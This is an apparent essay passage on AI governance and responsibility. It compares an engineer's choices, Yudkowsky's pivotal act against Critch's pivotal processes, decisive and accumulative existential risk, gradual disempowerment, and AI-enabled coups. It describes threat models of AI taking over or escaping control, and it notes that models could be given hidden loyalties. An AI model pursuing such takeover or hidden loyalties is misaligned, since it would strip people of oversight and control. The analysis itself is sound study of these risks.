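| Choice | Expected effects | Nefsky's idea of helping | Integrity and complicity | Young's shared responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the concern | Largest with new evidence or when others are close to a threshold | Helps if the launch could go ahead for lack of objections | Shows disagreement, but the engineer still takes part | Good, and better with colleagues |
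| Refuse the task | Depends on how well and how soon somebody else does it | Helps if enough refusals could stop the work | Keeps the engineer out of this task | Most useful if it leads others to act |
| Leave | Depends on the replacement and the next job | Helps if enough departures could change the company | Ends the engineer's part, but doesn't undo earlier work | Gives up influence inside, may gain freedom outside |
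| Stay and do the work | Good only if the engineer does more good there than a replacement would | Silence doesn't help | Hardest to defend if the work itself is wrong | Acceptable only if the engineer uses the position to press for change |

The four choices can also follow one another, and the order matters. Suppose a project will do 1,000 units of harm. Raising a concern has a 5% chance of stopping it, while refusing would prevent 145 units on average, because any replacement would be a little slower or worse. Refusing at once prevents 145 units. Objecting first, and refusing only if that fails, prevents

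0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 145 ≈ 188 units.

Objecting first is usually better because it keeps the other choices open. But if the objection gives a manager time to find a replacement, a later refusal might prevent only 50 units. The total then falls to about 98, and the engineer would have done better to refuse without warning.

Leaving needs the most thought, because it permanently removes someone who cares about the problem. If the objectors leave one by one, the company may end up with only people who don't object, and the 20 people whose signatures could have delayed a launch will be working for 20 other employers. But many people stay for money, friendship or habit and tell themselves they are staying for influence. They can test this by writing down what they expect to change within a year and checking afterwards whether they changed it.

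The theories agree most closely about work that is seriously wrong in itself, such as deliberately hiding a dangerous test result from regulators. An engineer who does this deceives people directly, and a colleague's willingness to do it would be no defence. The theories disagree most about ordinary work at a company that may be doing harm as a whole, where a careful engineer could reasonably either stay or leave.

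### The people with more power

Focusing on engineers' responsibility can help executives. If safety depends on each employee's conscience, an executive can respond to every failure with another training course. Ali and Christin (2023) report the criticism that companies use their ethics programmes to protect their reputations and to keep debate about ethics within limits that suit the business.

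In the example of the 400 staff, an engineer who knows nothing about the others has a one in 400 chance of deciding whether to delay the launch. An executive who can delay it alone is certain to decide the outcome. If a delay prevents 40,000 units of harm, the engineer prevents 100 units on average by choosing to delay, and the executive prevents all 40,000. The executive also usually knows more about the risks and has less to fear from saying no. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility between companies according to what each contributes, knows, controls and could prevent. By the same standard, most of the responsibility for a reckless launch falls on whoever approved it.

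That doesn't excuse the engineer, because responsibility is not a fixed amount that people have to divide. A driver who speeds isn't less to blame because the car's maker ignored a fault in the brakes. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that engineers should concentrate on ethical questions within their own area, where they can influence the answer. If a manager asks a team to keep birds off a property, for example, the team can compare methods before building anything. This is sensible advice as long as engineers don't define their area so narrowly that they ignore how others will use their work, as many of the people Widder and Nafus interviewed did.

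Executives can also change how much an engineer can achieve by objecting. If a company lets any safety reviewer delay a launch for a week by giving written reasons, one person can have an effect without 19 others joining the objection. An executive who could introduce such a rule but chooses not to shares responsibility for the objections that staff never made because they thought objecting would be useless.

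## Should AI governance aim at a few decisive points or at many small changes?

A company can spread power among many people by letting any safety reviewer delay a launch. A government could instead give one office the power to license every launch. People who fund AI governance or work on it often have to choose between such approaches because money is limited. Each approach rests on a *theory of change*, the steps by which people expect an action to reach its goal. Among those who fear that AI could kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Andrew Critch set out the two sides most clearly in 2022.

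### The argument for a pivotal act

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A *pivotal act* is one deliberate action, usually by a small group, meant to secure a good long-run outcome from AI. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argued that somebody would have to carry one out. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost all mental work at least as well as people. His argument runs roughly as follows:

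1. A sufficiently powerful AGI will kill everyone unless its makers have reliably given it safe goals. They have to succeed the first time, because nobody survives a failure.
2. Other developers will soon catch up. Two years after the leader can build such a system, five others will be able to.
3. If the leading developers all agree to hold back, they only gain time, unless progress in chips and software stops everywhere.
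4. A weak AI may be safe, but building one doesn't stop somebody else from building a dangerous one.
5. The first group with a powerful AGI it can trust must therefore use it to stop the others. Any AI strong enough for that job is also strong enough to be dangerous.

Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act is deliberately extreme, and he says he doesn't advocate it. He uses it to show how much power he thinks a pivotal act would take.

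Many people missed the strict meaning of "pivotal act." *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* recalls that Yudkowsky reserved the term for actions that make a large positive difference a billion years later. Raising the chance of a good future from 10% to 90% would qualify, but raising it from 50% to 51% would not, though it would be very desirable. The strict definition stops researchers from calling any pleasant project vital because of some long chain of possible benefits. It also excludes almost every small choice, but that doesn't show that small choices are worthless. Eighty separate efforts that each added one percentage point would also raise the chance from 10% to 90%, though whether such efforts do add up is an empirical question.

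Premises 2 and 3 look weaker than they did in 2022, because governments may be able to use chip controls to hold weaker developers back for some time, although better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given ability. The argument depends mostly on premise 1. Yudkowsky thinks people could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited attempts, so he should see some value in extra time. But he expects many faults to appear only in systems powerful enough to kill everyone. If so, years of practice on weaker systems would teach people too little.

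### Critch's alternative

Critch, an AI researcher, agrees that AGI could cause extinction and that somebody will probably build an unsafe one if the world allows it. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch (2022) rejects the conclusion because it wrongly assumes that the company with the first AGI must do everything itself. He argues that long before the company has AGI, it will have developed other surprising abilities. It can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible, and those outsiders can help regulate the technology.

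He also thinks merely intending a pivotal act does harm. Rivals who learn of the plan will fear for their property and perhaps their safety, so they will race harder and take more risks. The company will have to hire people who are willing to break the law against competitors, and its chief executive may wonder whether they would also break it against the company. If the team gets a powerful AI, its members will feel pressure to use it before anyone can intervene.

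In a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed a *pivotal process*, a series of steps by many institutions that together secure the same outcome. In his example, different states and companies each build part of a far more secure internet that can shut down equipment running rogue AI. He doesn't predict that such a process will succeed, but he argues that it would be safer, because the world would change piece by piece, and easier, because nobody would seem to be planning to change it alone.

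In a reply beneath the essay, Yudkowsky asked who would control this system, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He wrote that a plan sounds less frightening when its steps are vague. This is a good objection to Critch's example, since ten governments acting together can coerce another country just as a single government can. But it doesn't address Critch's point about intentions, which would apply to a company's secret plan even if the plan were technically sound.

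The other common reply to Critch is that he is too hopeful about outsiders. One commenter on his first essay asked what good it does to call something the United Nations' job if nobody can persuade the UN to care. Later events partly support Critch. After the Hugging Face breach, AI workers asked the US government for ways to pace development, and several states have passed safety laws. But the breach was an accident rather than a demonstration, and most of the new rules require tests and reports without limiting how powerful a model may be.

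### How sudden, and how likely?

Jan Kulveit, who also criticised Mechanize's determinism, objected in a comment on Critch's second essay that the idea of a pivotal act draws people towards sharp turns and dramatic deeds. He said it leaves out questions such as which small shifts would together move the equilibrium, the pattern that developers settle into as they respond to one another. One such shift might lead another fifth of AI developers to take safety seriously each year. In a related discussion, he compared AI to a nuclear power station, where heroic firefighters sometimes prevent a disaster but most of the safety comes from many layers of protection that stop one failure from causing the next.

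Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, answered that small, steady gains would be too slow. He expected the first AGI to destroy the world within a few years unless a pivotal act or process was complete by then, and careful projects to be slower than careless ones. Extra procedures could make a careful project less likely to do harm itself but leave everyone in more danger from other projects. He compared this to American regulators delaying Covid tests early in the pandemic, which prevented some harm from bad tests but allowed much more harm from the lack of tests. Bensinger welcomed work on pivotal processes but objected to making pivotal acts shameful to discuss, because humanity might need one.

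Much of this disagreement depends on two forecasts, the first of which is how suddenly AI will progress. If abilities grow gradually, engineers can learn something about each model from the one before it and adapt their existing tests and safeguards. Bensinger expects a jump at some point because physics, biology and chemistry all require the same skills of forming and testing ideas, so a system that gains those skills will master many sciences together. Kulveit suspects that such arguments mostly express people's prior expectations about machines that nobody has built. AI has since advanced very quickly, but over a long series of models and unevenly between tasks, which so far fits gradual change better than a single jump. Still, fast gradual progress can leave a parliament with as little time to act as a jump would.

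They also disagree about how likely disaster is if nobody does anything drastic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that many small reforms would cut the annual risk of catastrophe by a fifth each year. A small group could instead attempt a pivotal act that has a 50% chance of securing safety and a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe.

| Annual risk at the start | Total risk with gradual reform | Total risk with the pivotal act |
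|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 81% | 50% |

Even if two people agree about everything else, the one who believes the first row will think the act reckless, while the one who believes the second will think it reckless to rely on reform. Bensinger disliked this framing because he saw a pivotal act as a particular key for a particular lock, not as a desperate gamble. But the chance that such an act would work still has to be estimated, and Kulveit put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at only about 2% to 5%.

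The rows are also not fully independent. If Critch is right that preparing for such an act makes rivals race, several companies each preparing one could raise the annual risk from about 2% towards 30%, creating the conditions that seem to justify the act.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

People who study *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, make a similar division. The familiar view, which Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the *decisive* hypothesis in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, is that a catastrophe would come from one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent AI pursuing a harmless-sounding goal and taking the resources people need to live. In her *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Greenhouse gases build up in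 a comparable way, though each emission seems minor.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven attack cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people who no longer trust any news source can't agree on what happened. Riots spread, and regional conflicts become wars.

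Earlier events made the attack decisive. Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 100 units, and 50 separate harms each reduce that limit by one. An attack that causes a shock of 54 units then destroys it, because the limit has fallen to 50. An investigator who looked only at the last day would blame the attackers alone, since the society would have survived without the attack. But it would also have survived if people had prevented any five of the 50 harms, because the limit would then have been 55.

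Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly Covid disrupted economies everywhere. Covid shows how a crisis can spread, but most economies later recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. She also considers the objection that nobody can track so many interacting harms. She accepts that the complexity is real and calls for monitoring and computer simulations. That is a sensible research plan, but monitoring requires knowing roughly where the dangerous thresholds lie, and she leaves it to others to find them.

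The two hypotheses imply different institutions. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control, with international monitoring of advanced AI and emergency plans, much as governments try to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do. She would combine the two approaches, which seems right while nobody knows which hypothesis is closer to the truth.

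### Losing influence without a crash

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that needs no hostile AI, no sudden jump in ability and no collapse. They argue in six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, for instance by voting or by boycotting a company. They also do it without trying, because these systems can't work without them. About 60% of America's national income pays for labour, and consumers buy about 70% of what the country produces. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials.
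3. AI that does the work better and more cheaply makes people less necessary. A company that insists on human staff loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that insists on human officials may fall behind its rivals.
4. Where systems already reward harmful results, such as content that people can't stop watching, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one system speeds up the loss in the others.
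6. In the end, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may struggle even to feed themselves.

Oil states are the main evidence for the third step. A government funded by oil needs less tax from its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them, and it can use the oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. This doesn't prove that the same will happen everywhere. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can survive the change if they are strong when it begins.

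Culture has been limited in a similar way, because ideas that ruined the people who held them have tended to disappear along with those people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, calls it a great point that this limit no longer applies once society can run without human labour. AI systems could go on spreading an idea that was disastrous for everyone who believed it.

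A company that grows rich by replacing its staff with AI illustrates the fifth step. It spends part of the money on lobbying against limits on automation, the limits weaken, and it replaces more people. The government could respond by taxing AI and paying every citizen an income, but citizens would then rely on the state at a time when it needed them less and less. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because the remedy protects people's income by making it depend more on their political influence, which is also weakening.

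Ordinary statistics might not reveal the problem, because people could become richer than ever while making fewer of the decisions that matter. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which have little influence on the states around them even though their artists have better tools and larger audiences than before. They suggest tracking the share of national income that AI produces, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to follow.

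One objection is that people could own shares in AI companies, or vote to tax them, to keep both their income and their power. Kulveit and colleagues cite a comparison with the English landowners who held most of the wealth before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This shows that owning old assets doesn't guarantee lasting power. But the landowners kept a great deal of influence for generations, and a democracy could pass many laws in that time.

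Others reply that voters would notice and use the state to restrain the economy, or that cultural change would restrain the state. Kulveit (2025), in *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, compares such replies to a shell game because each moves the problem to another system. An economist relies on politics to fix it and a political scientist relies on culture, but neither checks whether that other system is also becoming less dependent on people.

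He is right that a remedy has to work in all three systems at once. But the links between them can also spread improvement. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that these links favour neither good nor bad results, so a state that protected its citizens' influence could also strengthen their position in the economy. Whether the links spread improvement or harm depends on how fast each system changes, which the paper does not estimate.

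A third objection is that an AI that really did what its user wanted would protect the user's interests. This would help, and Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that could argue for people at machine speed. But companies and governments will give most of the instructions, so each AI could do exactly what its owner asked while people as a whole lost control. In the same way, each Ithaca traveller chose the trip they wanted, and together they lost the railway. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this, and they regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because any country or company that ignores them gains an advantage.

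### What happens to small choices when machines do the work?

If staff, officials and soldiers have influence because institutions need them, automation reduces the effect of each person's refusal. For example, if a fifth of an agency's staff refuse to carry out an order, their refusal has more effect when machines can't cover for them.

| Share of the work that people do | Work that stops when a fifth of them refuse |
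|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 2% |
| 1% | 0.2% |

This table assumes that all work matters equally. If the few remaining people do something that all other work depends on, such as approving changes before a launch, they could stop far more than 2% of the work. Their influence may therefore rise before it falls. Wages follow this path in a simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They grow at first, as people concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do, then collapse before machines take over the last of those tasks. An engineer who supervises AI models today may have more influence than one who typed code in 2022, but may have very little in a few years.

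AI can also make one person more effective. A resident with a good model can work through a thousand pages of planning documents in an evening, and a small charity can write a serious legal complaint. But developers and ministries have the same tools and can afford many more copies of them, so it isn't clear that ordinary people gain relative to those they are trying to influence.

The loss of human staff matters most when someone tries to seize power. Tom Davidson and colleagues argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who want to take over a country have always needed many helpers, who can refuse, leak the plan or not turn up. Leaders who can replace these helpers with obedient AI no longer face this check. Suppose a plot needs 200 officers, and each independently has a 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. If obedient AI replaces 180 of the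 officers, that chance rises to 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

The true figures would be less extreme, because officers' decisions are not independent. The machines could also refuse illegal orders if their makers had trained them to. Such training would restore the check, but the check would then depend on far fewer people, because a small team of engineers, or someone who secretly altered their work, could decide how all 180 machines behaved. Davidson and colleagues therefore want AI developers and governments to prevent hidden loyalties in models and to stop any small group from having sole access to the most powerful ones.

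This is a good reason to think many small choices count for more now than they will later. It applies more to strikes and refusals than to votes, which don't depend on having a job. It is also a reason to prefer choices with lasting results. Unlike Google's pledge on weapons, an independent inspector, a legal right to report dangers, or a model that won't help anyone break the law may outlast the bargaining power of the staff who won it.

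### Control points and dispersed change

Most practical proposals are much less dramatic than a pivotal act. Some focus on *control points*, where a few people can affect everything that follows, such as the supply of advanced chips or permission to release a model. Others try to change professional norms, local rules and what the public will accept.

| | Control points | Dispersed change |
|---|---|---|
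| Who has to act | A few governments or companies | Many people, though seldom everyone |
| Time needed | Hours to a few years | Often years or decades |
| Reversing a mistake | One office can do it, if it is willing | Slow, because many people have to change their habits |
| Risk of concentrated power | High | Lower, though organised or wealthy groups can still dominate |

How many people must act depends on the kind of harm. If 20 developers each have an independent 95% chance of following a safety norm, and each one who ignores it does a twentieth of the damage, the norm prevents 95% of the harm on average. But if a single careless developer can cause a catastrophe, all 20 must comply, and the chance of that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Norms are therefore well suited to problems like flattery by chatbots or errors in welfare decisions, where every improvement helps someone. For a danger that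 one developer could impose on everyone, a control point that covers all 20 is much more valuable, even if some people get around it, as they do with chip export controls.

Which approach is better can depend on how much time is available. Suppose a control point would halve a certain risk at once, while new professional norms would reduce it by 80% but take ten years to establish and have no effect before then. The norms are the better choice only if the chance of having ten years is above 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. People who expect sudden progress will put that chance much lower, which is one reason Yudkowsky and Kulveit can prefer different proposals from the same list.

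Control points work better when nobody is sure what the right rule is, because one office can withdraw a mistake quickly, as Commerce withdrew its June letter. But officials often resist giving up a power they have used. The same office would also be the first target for anyone who wanted to control AI for their own ends. A licensing authority that can keep dangerous models off the market can do the same to the models of a president's critics. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about shifted burdens also applies here, because a state that controls AI on its citizens' behalf becomes more powerful just as it may be starting to need them less.

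### How each can prepare the other

Decisive action in a crisis usually depends on work that many people did beforehand. A commenter on Critch's first essay wrote that during Covid, rapid approval would have been much easier to get for someone who had already met the American drug regulator's staff, built vaccine factories and designed emergency trials. In AI, the equivalent work includes recording faults, agreeing on tests, training inspectors and drafting laws that will not pass this year.

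Such work can be very valuable even if it usually goes unused. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a serious accident in the next five years makes governments willing to act, and that preparation raises the chance that they then act well from 20% to 50%. The preparation adds 12 percentage points (0.4 × 0.3) to the chance of a good response. If 600 people each contribute a separate and equal part of that increase, each adds 0.02 percentage points, or one chance in 5,000. If a good response would save a million lives, each person's contribution saves 200 lives on average.

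Public habits can also make a law easier to pass, as happened when shoppers gave up CFC sprays before the American ban. Advocates of an AI treaty therefore have a reason to care about professional norms, and those working on such norms should consider which later decision the norms would make easier.

Decisive acts can also make small choices more effective. An engineer with doubts about a launch has a better chance of stopping it if the law requires the company to report incidents and protects people who speak up. A company can more easily afford a careful testing team if inspectors make its rivals pay for one too. A pause in development would give researchers time to find faults and officials time to learn how to check for them, but if hardly anyone did that work, the danger would remain when the pause ended.

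The two approaches can damage each other when people ignore this connection. A sudden government order may push customers towards models without safeguards, as the June letter may have done. Local rules that differ between towns may lead companies to demand one weak national rule that overrides them.

Legislators can reduce the risk of concentrated power by dividing authority over a control point among many people. A law could require a regulator and an independent auditor to agree before a dangerous model goes on sale, make both publish their reasons, and give staff at either organization a protected way to object. The temporary emergency power that the Center for American Progress proposes would fit this design if each restriction ended after 30 days unless a court or the legislature renewed it.
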